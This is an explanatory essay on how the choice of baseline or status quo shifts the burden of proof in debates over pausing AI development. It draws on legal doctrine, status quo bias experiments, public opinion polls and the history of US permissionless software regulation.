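# Which state of affairs counts as the status quo in AI development

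## What a status quo is and why it settles who must argue

The status quo is the state of affairs that people treat as present or normal. In most policy disputes it is obvious. If a resident wants a town to lower its speed limit, everyone can see that the lower limit would be the change. The status quo is harder to identify for advanced AI because development is already under way, but the result that people fear or hope for does not exist yet. In 2023 one person could describe the normal state as a world with no machine smarter than people, and another as a world in which laboratories kept releasing stronger models. Both descriptions were accurate, but who had to justify themselves depended on which one was used.

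Two texts from 2023 disagree about who must make the case. In March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. (No pause followed.) The letter said that powerful AI systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects ..." and their risks manageable. On this view, a laboratory must justify training a stronger model before it starts. Some months later, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the burden falls on those who want a pause, because "we don't enforce pauses on most new technologies". For her, laboratories may continue unless advocates of a pause make a good enough case.

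A baseline is the state of affairs against which people measure a change, harm, cost or risk. A default is what happens, or what the rules permit, if nobody decides otherwise. The two can differ. For example, a government may measure pollution against how clean a river was a century ago, while its law lets a factory keep discharging into the river until somebody obtains an order against it. The burden of proof is the duty to give sufficient reasons, and whoever has it loses if their reasons fall short.

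The terms are connected by the old rule that whoever wants to leave the baseline must argue for leaving it. The English logician Richard Whately gave a classic statement of this rule in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1836 edition). He argued that existing institutions have a presumption in their favor, since "a change is not a good in itself" and the person who demands one should show cause. He added that a presumption is not an estimate of probability. A court that presumes a prisoner innocent requires the accuser to make the case, without judging that the prisoner is probably innocent. Similarly, someone could suspect that a halt to AI training would be wise and still think that its advocates bear the burden of proof.

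### Three duties under one name

The phrase "burden of proof" covers several duties, which people who argue about AI tend to confuse. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a US Supreme Court decision about schooling for disabled children, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor repeated a treatise's complaint that the term is among the "slipperiest" in the law, and distinguished two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be, which is more likely than not in an ordinary civil suit and beyond a reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

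The case shows how much the burden of persuasion can matter. Brian Schaffer's parents thought a Maryland school district had offered him an inadequate plan, and they wanted it to pay for private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. After a federal court put the burden on the district, the same judge found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then put the burden on whichever party seeks relief, which here meant the parents. O'Connor quoted the usual reason, that the plaintiff is normally the one who wants to change the present state of affairs. The statute also had a separate default that kept the child in his current placement during the dispute, regardless of who bore the burden.

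The burdens of production and persuasion need not fall on the same party. The signatories of the pause letter gave their reasons first, so they took on the burden of production. They left the burden of persuasion with the laboratories and set a very high standard, asking for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Their footnote to that phrase cites the OECD's AI principles, which set a much weaker standard, requiring only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Belrose asked pause advocates to show that the benefits of a pause would clearly and significantly outweigh the costs.

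Belrose then spent most of the essay arguing that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe, although by her own account she only needed to rebut the other side. Whately compared someone who holds the presumption to a garrison in a fortress, which may be strong enough to fight in the open field but should not give up the walls. In his view, such a person may offer extra proof but should tell the audience that it is extra, as Belrose did at the start of the essay.

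### Four baselines for one proposal

Suppose a government had ordered every AI laboratory in the spring of 2023 to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Whether the order counts as a change depends on which baseline is used.

| Baseline | Effect of a six-month halt | Who owes the argument |
|---|---|---|
| No superhuman AI exists | None | Whoever wants to build it |
| Today's systems stay, but nobody trains a stronger one | Keeps this state in place for six months | Whoever wants to begin the next training run |
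| Development continues on its current trend | Interrupts it | Whoever wants the halt |
| Current law continues | Changes it, unless laboratories halt voluntarily | Whoever wants the order |

The signatories' position was closest to the baseline that keeps existing systems. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that systems already on the market could remain in use. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that the letter concerned only systems stronger than GPT-4 that nobody had developed yet. Whately reasoned similarly about the Protestant reformers, writing that they had to justify each thing they altered but nothing they left alone. But some people wanted an earlier baseline. David Manheim, who took part in an online debate about pausing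 that autumn, was surprised to meet a sizeable group who wanted to roll AI back to before GPT-4.

Someone who takes the absence of superhuman AI as the status quo can be more permissive than the signatories were. A training run that produces a somewhat better chatbot does not change that status quo, so builders would have to justify only the run that produces superhuman AI. But people may not know beforehand which run that will be, which is a reason to ask for the justification early.

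The halt looks like an obvious departure from the trend baseline, but it might have restricted what laboratories were allowed to do without much changing what they did. The blogger Scott Alexander, summing up the same debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), wrote that most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

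Unlike the other candidates for the status quo, current law changes whenever the legislature acts. In 2023 American law set no limit on the size of a training run, so a compulsory halt would have been the change. Had Congress passed a halt with no end date, that would have become current law, and the laboratories would have had to argue for its repeal. Whately described a similar reversal in religion. The first Christians had to make their case to a pagan world, but the burden passed to Christianity's critics once it was established. Whately also noticed that two parties can hold opposite presumptions at once, as an Anglican and a Presbyterian may each presume in favour of the church they already belong to. An engineer who trains models every day and a citizen who never asked for them are in much the same situation.

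### A level and a trend

Part of the disagreement comes from describing the status quo as either a level (what exists now) or a trend (what is under way). Stopping a moving train, for example, leaves the track ahead as empty as it was, but the passengers feel a change because the train's motion has ended. The stop therefore keeps things as they are only if the status quo is the empty track rather than the train's motion.

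Belrose compared a pause with a counterfactual baseline, meaning how things would have gone without it. She worried about computer hardware, which most pause proposals don't restrict. If chips double in performance for their price every two and a half years, as they did from 2006 to 2021, then after ten years developers would have chips with 16 times the performance for their price, and could use them all as soon as the pause ended. AI would then leap ahead instead of improving in steps that people can test and correct. Compared with a fixed level of AI development, a pause that ends puts the world back where it was, but compared with the trend it leaves the world somewhere new and, Belrose thought, more dangerous.

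At the same doubling rate, hardware would improve by about 15 percent in six months (2 to the power 0.2). Alexander's claim that even a short pause would end in one giant jump therefore seems overstated for chips. Belrose's objection is much stronger against a decade-long pause than against the one the signatories asked for.

Levels also have a problem, because a world without superhuman AI would keep changing too. Alexander expected a future without AI to be "short and grim". He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, and the chance that a world without it ends in extinction or steep decline within a century at more than 50 percent, with engineered pathogens as the most likely cause. These are one writer's guesses, and Alexander still thought that short, well-aimed pauses could be worthwhile. But anyone who treats the absence of AI as a safe baseline has to account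 for what else would happen in the meantime.

### Reasons to put the burden on builders

The best general reason is that some harms cannot be undone. Under the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, governments should not delay preventive measures because they lack full scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the principle to human extinction by AI. It argues that states have a duty under international law to regulate even though scientists have no agreed probability for extinction, but acknowledges that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact contours.

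Taken strictly, this version only lowers the standard of proof for people who want restrictions, and does not require a builder to prove anything. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* (1998) contains the stronger version, which places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public. But that duty begins only when an activity "raises threats of harm", so a critic must first show that a threat exists. The participants also wanted decision-makers to examine every alternative, "including no action". No action means training no model if the decision-maker is a company, but passing no law if it is a legislature, so the question of the baseline remains.

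Builders also know more than outsiders about their own systems. In *Schaffer* the parents relied on a rule of fairness that nobody should have to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". The rule seems to fit AI laboratories well, since they hold the unreleased models, training records and internal test results. But O'Connor refused to apply it to schools, because parents could already see all the records and get an independent evaluation at public expense. By that reasoning, the more outsiders can inspect, the less reason there is to shift the burden to the laboratory.

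The signatories complicated this argument when they wrote that not even the creators of these systems can understand or reliably predict them. If that is right, builders have less private knowledge than a school district does, but they are still best placed to run the tests. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend an "affirmative safety" approach, in which developers have to demonstrate safety, and favor caution where data are limited.

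### Reasons to put the burden on restrictors

The presumption in favour of liberty can conflict with the presumption in favour of whatever already exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996), John Stuart Mill held that the burden of proof lies "with those who are against liberty", and later liberals such as Joel Feinberg and John Rawls agreed. On this view, people may act without permission, and anyone who wants to stop them by law must justify doing so. Whately similarly thought that every restriction is in itself an evil, and he used this to argue for removing old restrictions, which the presumption for whatever exists would protect.

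A new restriction on a current practice goes against both presumptions, which I suspect is why Belrose's view seems like common sense to so many people.

If we describe the status quo as a world without superhuman AI, the presumption against change and the presumption against restriction no longer place the burden of proof on the same side. Those who want to build superhuman AI must justify the change, and those who want to restrict it must justify the restriction.

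The public can also invoke liberty against a builder. On the republican view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces from Cicero to Philip Pettit, a person is unfree when subject to someone else's arbitrary power, even if that person never uses it. The signatories' complaint that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" is close to this idea.

Belrose argued from how new technologies are usually treated. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared, replied that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so their treatment is a poor guide to AI. The signatories had already listed exceptions: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities. Much of the dispute over the burden of proof is therefore about whether AI should be treated like cloning or like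 an ordinary invention.

Irreversible harm can count against a restriction as well. Belrose feared that a worldwide ban would need a global authority strong enough to risk permanent tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe. Alexander called worries about world dictatorship silly, arguing that treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or because they don't work. If Belrose is right, though, anyone who believes in precaution has to apply it to the ban too.

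### When the burden decides the outcome

Who bears the burden of proof does not matter if the evidence is clear. If tests showed beyond dispute that the next model was harmless, or that it was lethal, the answer would be the same either way. The Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, for example, affected only cases in which the evidence was evenly balanced, and it decided those cases in favor of the worker claiming benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). O'Connor remarked in *Schaffer* that the evidence is evenly balanced in very few cases.

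Who has the burden of proof rarely matters when the standard is "more likely than not", but it matters much more often under a higher standard. Let p be the probability, on the available evidence, that training the next model would do more good than harm, and let s be the standard of proof. If builders have the burden, training goes ahead only when p is at least s. If restrictors have it, training stops only when p is at most 1 − s. For values of p in between, the outcome depends on who has the burden. When s is 0.5, this happens only at an exact tie. When s is 0.95, it happens for any p between 0.05 and 0.95, so two people who agree that p is 0.8 will reach opposite verdicts if they place the burden differently.

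The signatories wanted the required confidence to rise with the size of a system's potential effects, which makes this range widest for the most powerful systems. Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus about those systems. If we dropped the standard of proof and compared expected benefits with expected harms, the burden would matter only at a tie, but we would still have to choose a baseline for measuring the harms.

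## Experiments on status quo bias and polls about slowing AI

A six-month halt to AI training can be described as a change or as no change, depending on the baseline. If people judged options only on their merits, the description would not affect how many supported the halt. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption since around 1980, mostly with questions about money, disease and vaccines, and have often found that the description does affect people's choices.

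### The same option, labelled as the current one

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. In one question the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose between four investments. Some students inherited a plain sum of money. For others, the great-uncle had already put much of it into one of the four, and they had to decide whether to leave it there or switch, at an insignificant cost in taxes and fees. Each student saw only one version. These are the percentages who chose each investment:

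| Investment | When it was the current holding | When there was no current holding | When another investment was the current holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39 | 32 | 29 |
| High-risk shares | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| Treasury securities | 29 | 18 | 17 |
| Municipal bonds | 47 | 32 | 21 |

Each of the four investments was chosen most often when it was the current holding. The individual figures are shaky (the 47 percent is 9 students out of 19), but the pattern held across the questionnaire. In 46 of 66 cases, an option was chosen most often when it was the current one, less often when no option was labeled as current, and least often when a different option was the current one.

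In the pooled answers, if a share n of students picks an option when no option is labeled as current, then roughly 0.17 + 0.83n pick it when it is labeled as current, and roughly 0.83n pick it when another option is. The difference between the two labeled cases is about 17 percentage points, whatever n is. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated this with an election between two equally popular candidates, which the incumbent would win by 59 to 41.

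The students were making hypothetical choices for no money, which might make them careless. But the same paper found a substantial bias in real decisions, such as Harvard employees' choices of health insurance. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions online with two samples of just over 300 Americans each. They reproduced the effect for dividing a budget, investing an inheritance and choosing a college job, but not for choosing the color of a car. In 1988 the car question had produced the largest jump of any four-option question, with the share choosing red rising from 15 percent to 53 percent when red was the current color. So the bias seems real, but some of the original figures were probably too large.

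A default can affect choices in a similar way even if it has no history. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the form treated them as non-donors unless they changed it, 42 percent agreed to donate. When it treated them as donors, 82 percent did, and with no default, 79 percent did. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

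Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, so averages of published results are usually too high. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a pool of more than 200 studies of "nudges", which are small changes to how a choice is presented. The average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. This doesn't refute the default effect, because defaults were only one kind of nudge in the pool and some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero, but it is a reason to distrust any precise figure for the size of the default effect.

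### Gains, losses and doing nothing

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman varied the baseline in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. A second group read the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain option.

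Counting the people saved uses a counterfactual baseline, the untreated epidemic, while counting the dead uses a historical one, the healthy population before the disease. People tended to choose the safe option when an outcome looked like a gain and to gamble when it looked like a loss.

This framing effect has held up better than most findings of its period. In the Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014), 36 research groups repeated the experiment and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, about half the original. Alexander Steiger and Anton Kühberger (2018) corrected an older meta-analysis for publication bias, which raised its estimate from 0.31 to 0.52, close to the Many Labs figure. Researchers still dispute what the effect means. David Mandel (2014) found that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly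 200". If this explanation is right, some of the people who switched were responding to what they thought were different facts.

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that prevented the flu but could itself kill. They asked how many vaccine deaths people would accept before refusing to vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000, but many people set their limit much lower.

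Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) argued that the answer scale had produced much of this reluctance, and they did not find the bias when they measured it differently. A meta-analysis of 21 samples by Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues (2022) found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions. The meta-analysis also found some signs of publication bias, and most corrections for it reduced the effect without removing it.

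In most experiments, doing nothing also keeps things as they are, so status quo bias is hard to tell apart from omission bias, the preference for inaction. In 1992 Ritov and Baron separated the two with stories in which things would change unless somebody acted. People mainly favored inaction rather than the present state of affairs. AI policy has the same structure, because AI capabilities will keep changing if a legislature does nothing. A legislator with omission bias will therefore let development continue, while one who wants to keep the world as it is will have to act.

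### What pollsters asked about AI

Polls about AI use several baselines. Pollsters most often ask whether the current speed of development is right. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked people how they felt about "the current pace" of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) report answers to similar questions. Quinnipiac University (2026) instead used people's own expectations as the baseline. People who say that AI is moving faster than they expected may not object to its speed.

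In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults a broader question and released the survey alongside a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" and were told that many researchers expected it to follow expert-level AI rapidly, possibly within weeks, and that critics warned of "extreme risks" while proponents promised "enormous benefits". They then chose how such AI should be developed, with options ranging from never to as quickly as possible.

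The AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI regulation, offered voters pairs of policies, whose wordings appear in its *AI Toplines* (2026). The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved them safe. "Guardrails" would require safety and security measures for the most advanced models. "No regulation" would leave users responsible for illegal activity.

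| Survey | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% never, or only once proven safe and controllable; 5% "as quickly as possible" |
| Pew Research Center, Feb. 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Feelings about "the current pace" | 57% too fast, 26% right, 2% too slow, 15% not sure |
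| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Pace compared with what people expected | 51% faster, 38% about as fast, 8% not as fast |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation, 19% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails, 13% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation, 14% not sure |
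| AP-NORC, Sept. 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The best-known figure from the Future of Life Institute's survey is 5 percent. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes this as the share in favor of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", a phrase Fortune (2025) repeated. But those respondents had chosen the answer that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible". About 11 percent more wanted superhuman AI to be developed through normal business processes, which arguably better describes what was happening in 2025. Counting both groups as supporters of the status quo gives about 16 percent.

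Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That number includes people who were undecided and people content with normal business.

The same survey also asked people to rate several approaches separately, and they could support as many as they liked. Among the respondents who knew least about AI, 39 percent supported unrestricted development. This group made up 15 percent of the sample, so those supporters alone account for about 6 percent of all adults, more than the 5 percent in the headline. Still, 73 percent overall supported slow and heavily regulated development, so a fairer label for the status quo would not have produced a majority for it.

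### What wording can explain

YouGov, a polling company, did randomize its wording, in April 2023. It had already asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, in a question that mentioned the technology leaders who wanted one and their fears. Critics thought this was slanted, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens and assigned each of them to one of three versions at random:

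| Version | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 57% | 22% |
| With the leaders' fears | 61% | 19% |
| With the leaders' fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But with about 330 people per version, chance alone can produce a difference of about 7 points, so the poll could have missed a modest effect. The gap between the two polls was larger, with the same question mentioning the leaders' fears getting 69 percent support in the first and 61 percent in the second. The polls differed in date, population sampled and which questions came first, and any of these might explain the gap.

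All three versions also described the pause as something new. None told people that a pause was in force and asked whether laboratories should be allowed to start again, although Samuelson and Zeckhauser's results would make that the most interesting change to test. Two later experiments randomized other things. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied whether a proposed rule was meant to protect people or promote innovation, who would write it, and whether it would be national or international. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied whether the text people read described AI in human terms.

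If the label "current" had the same effect in an opinion poll as it had on those students, it could move an answer by about 17 points. That estimate is generous, since the car question failed to replicate. An effect that large could account for the differences between the polls on pace, where the share answering "too fast" runs from 57 to 64 percent. Some of the variation has other causes. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports only three answers for AP-NORC's poll, while Pew also let people say they were not sure, which may be why a smaller share of Pew's respondents called the pace about right. The date of a poll matters too, as Sentience Institute found only 49 percent answering "too fast" in 2023.

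The gap between "too fast" and "too slow" is more than 50 points in each of these three polls, which is too large for wording to plausibly explain. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a survey of 1,741 registered voters, who still preferred rules to speed even if that might lose America its lead.

The fall in support for a ban from 63 percent to 21 percent probably reflects a change in the policy people were comparing with the ban, not a framing effect. Someone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least could give both answers without contradicting themselves. The same thing happened with local data centers. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57 percent preferred banning them to having them without AI rules, but only 38 percent preferred the ban when the data centers came with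 guardrails. Depending on which alternative a pollster chooses, journalists could truthfully report that most voters want a ban on stronger AI or that only a fifth do.

The form of a question also matters. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 82 percent of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". That is 18 points higher than the share who chose a similar position from a list in a Future of Life Institute poll. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so some of the gap probably comes from the format. To guard against this tendency, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people to rate both "I support" and "I oppose" versions of a sentence about regulation that slows AI, then combined the answers.

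Status quo bias may or may not help explain the majority for slowing down AI, depending on what people take the status quo to be. If they think of it as the current pace, the bias should push them toward answering "about right", so the majority chose "too fast" despite it. If they think of it as their life now, before more powerful AI arrives, the bias should push them toward "too fast". We can't tell from polls that ask only about pace which one people have in mind.

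### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to look for status quo bias without running an experiment in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Their example was human intelligence, which some people thought it would be bad to raise by technical means, but the test works for anything that can go up or down. If someone says that increasing it would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present value is the best one, or at least better than the values near it. There are usually many possible values, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were the best, and they need to explain why it is. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

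Bostrom and Ord partly reverse Whately's presumption in favor of existing arrangements by putting the burden of proof on anyone who defends a parameter's present value against both increases and decreases. A good explanation can meet this burden, and the burden alone doesn't establish that the value should change or in which direction.

The test also applies to the pace of AI progress. Someone might oppose slowing down because delay would postpone new medicines, for example. If they would like progress to go twice as fast, they pass the test, since they just prefer more speed. If they say that doubling the pace would leave no time to test models, they have to explain why today's pace strikes the right balance between medicines and testing. That pace results from investment, the supply of chips and competition between companies, and nobody set it with that balance in mind. The 19 to 27 percent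 who told pollsters that the pace is about right have the most to explain. The test does not yet apply to those who said "too fast", because they have not defended the current pace.

Suppose the people who want a slowdown would like the pace to be zero, so that nobody trains a stronger model than today's. They are then defending the current level of AI rather than a trend, and we can ask them whether weaker AI would be better still. If they think that both more and less capable models would be worse, they believe that AI has reached exactly the right level this year. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter were in this position because they wanted to stop at GPT-4 and keep it on the market, unlike the people who wanted to go back to before GPT-4. But the signatories could answer that people had already seen what existing systems did, while nobody could predict what a stronger one would do.

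### The double reversal test

Someone who rejects change in both directions may have a legitimate reason, since change itself can have drawbacks. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to check whether that is the real reason. They imagined a chemical in the water supply that would lower everyone's intelligence, and a treatment that would cancel the effect. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, and because the treatment still works, people will become more intelligent than they were before the chemical appeared. Anyone who would not undo the treatment at that point seems to think that higher intelligence is good, and so has a strong reason to favor the treatment even if there had never been a chemical.

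The AI version needs something outside anyone's control that changes the pace of progress. Suppose a new algorithm is about to double that pace, and someone happy with today's speed supports a limit on computing power to cancel the increase. Some years later, the algorithm's gains run out, and the limit would hold progress to half of today's speed if it stayed in force. Should the government lift it?

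If this person would keep the limit, they are willing to live with half the speed, and it is hard to see why they should not support a similar limit today. If they would lift it, they prefer today's speed for some reason other than inertia or the cost of changing, since both of those favor leaving the limit alone. The same test works in the other direction if a chip shortage halves the pace and a subsidy restores it. When the shortage ends and progress is about to double, the person has to decide whether to cancel the subsidy.

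### Reasons to favor what exists

Change takes money and effort. Samuelson and Zeckhauser deliberately left these burdens out of their investment question, but in real life they can justify keeping the status quo. If a law halved the pace of AI research, companies would break contracts and researchers would lose jobs, and a sudden doubling would cause disruption of its own. But most of this disruption would happen once, while the benefits of a better pace would last, so a large enough improvement would justify it. What counts as disruption also depends on the baseline. A halt would disrupt a laboratory's work, but it would give a rest to a teacher who has to redesign her exams each time a stronger model comes out, because for her the disruption is continued development.

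The risk of irreversible changes seems a more serious reply. If we slow down and regret it, we can speed up again, although Nora Belrose would warn that a sudden leap might follow. If we build a superintelligence and regret it, we may have no second chance. This is a good reason to treat the two directions differently, but it doesn't support the current pace in particular, because the same reasoning favors going slower than we are now. Bostrom and Ord pointed out that unforeseen consequences can be good as well as bad, so ignorance alone does not favor staying where we are. The argument that we have survived the present pace so far, and that any other would be a gamble, works better for a stable level than for a trend, because today's pace keeps producing systems that nobody has lived with.

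The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different defense of the status quo in *Rescuing Conservatism*, published after his death in 2009. He thought we have a reason to keep particular valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who loves an old tree doesn't want it replaced with a slightly finer one, and this doesn't seem like a mistake. A big enough improvement can outweigh this reason, and the reason doesn't apply to bad things, such as injustice.

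Jacob Nebel used this idea against the reversal test in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015). If existing valuable things deserve some loyalty, a person can rationally reject changes in both directions, even if the present state isn't the best one available, because each change would destroy something they have reason to keep. Nebel also argued that if rationality only requires people's preferences to fit together, it is hard to find anything irrational in preferring the status quo. So a person who fails the reversal test may have a bias or may value what exists for itself, and we cannot tell which from the test. Nebel's defense is a poor fit for the students who kept their great-uncle's bonds, since few people value a portfolio for itself.

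This kind of loyalty supports some baselines for AI much better than others. People can be attached to their trade, to a school where pupils write their own essays, or to a language community that faces competition from machine translation. These are particular existing things, and their defenders have a reason to resist AI that would displace them, even if the replacement were somewhat better. That reason would be weak against a cure for a common cancer, because Cohen did not argue for loyalty to diseases.

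A rate of progress is much harder to love in this way. A research community is also an existing thing of value, with its own skills and shared projects, and a halt could scatter it. That counts against disbanding the laboratories. But the same community could work on making existing models more reliable, so loyalty to it gives no reason to release stronger models at today's speed.

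## How American software came to be allowed by default

The pace of AI development depends partly on what a company must do before it releases a model. For most software, American law has long required nothing before release. A firm may sell a program as soon as the code works, and anyone who wants to stop the sale has to find a law that the program breaks. The internet, however, began under the opposite rule. The US government barred commercial use of the early network until the 1990s, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over it was "both anti-social and illegal". *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, recounts this history and defends the rule that replaced the ban.

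### The 1997 framework

On July 1, 1997, the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. According to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), eighteen federal agencies worked on it under presidential adviser Ira Magaziner, who described it as a government commitment not to act.

The same day, President Bill Clinton's *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997) told agency heads to let the private sector lead and to "refrain from imposing new and unnecessary regulations" on internet business. It also told them to revise or eliminate existing rules that got in the way.

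The White House gave several reasons. Companies feared that governments would demand licenses, control technical standards and set service providers' prices, and the administration wanted to stop such measures "before they take root". It also thought technology changed so quickly that most rules would be outdated before they took effect. And it doubted that sixty years of law on telephones, radio and television would suit the internet.

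Clinton's framework put the burden of proof on regulators. Officials should regulate only if they had to, and only for "an important goal on which there is a broad consensus". Whately's presumption in favor of existing institutions would have protected the old telecommunications rules, but online the framework gave priority to the presumption for liberty.

### Who pays when software causes harm

A firm that needs no approval may still hesitate if it expects lawsuits. Two other rules made lawsuits less of a worry.

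Congress passed the first, Section 230, in 1996. Under this law, the provider of an online service does not count as the publisher of information that somebody else supplied. A New York court had decided the year before that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Section 230 reversed that result. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that it protected even a company that had received complaints about a false post. Its exceptions include federal crimes and intellectual property. Thierer doubts that today's internet would exist without it.

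Judges made the second rule. Since the 1960s, American courts have applied strict liability to defective products, so an injured person must prove that a defect caused the injury but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts have been reluctant to extend this to software, which they have usually treated as a service or as information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It added that software might be a product when it fails to do its job, but later courts seldom followed that suggestion. Someone harmed by a program therefore usually has to prove negligence, often without seeing the code and after accepting a license that limits damages.

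In 1999, a firm could launch a discussion site without a federal agency reviewing the software first. If a user posted a libel, the victim could sue the user but not the firm. If a bug destroyed a customer's records, the customer had to show that the programmers had been careless and then overcome the license's limits on liability. The framework kept officials from holding up the launch, and the two liability rules limited what the firm might owe afterwards.

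Unlike software, new medicines are prohibited by default. After a liquid form of an antibacterial drug killed about a hundred Americans in 1937, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Even then, a manufacturer could start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within a set period. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress required evidence that a drug works and FDA approval before sale. If the FDA does nothing now, the drug stays off the market. This protects patients from bad drugs but also delays their access to good ones.

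### Permissionless innovation

Thierer turned the internet's default into a general principle called permissionless innovation. He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies and business models "unless a compelling case can be made" that an invention will seriously harm society, and that any problems can be dealt with later. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict the experiment, and expects them to meet it with a rigorous cost-benefit analysis.

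His main argument is that people find out what is wrong with a technology by using it, so a rule that stops them from trying it also stops them from learning how to make it safe. Nobody sees the loss, because the products that a ban prevents never exist. His best example is the early ban on internet commerce, because people could see what it had prevented only after the government lifted it.

Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he says treats an innovation as guilty until proven innocent. That description roughly fits the Wingspread Statement, but *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the European Union's version calls for weighing the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. Thierer wants officials to do the same before they restrict anything, so his approach differs from the EU's mainly in what should happen when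 the comparison is inconclusive. He would let the product go ahead, while a precautionary regulator could still hold it back.

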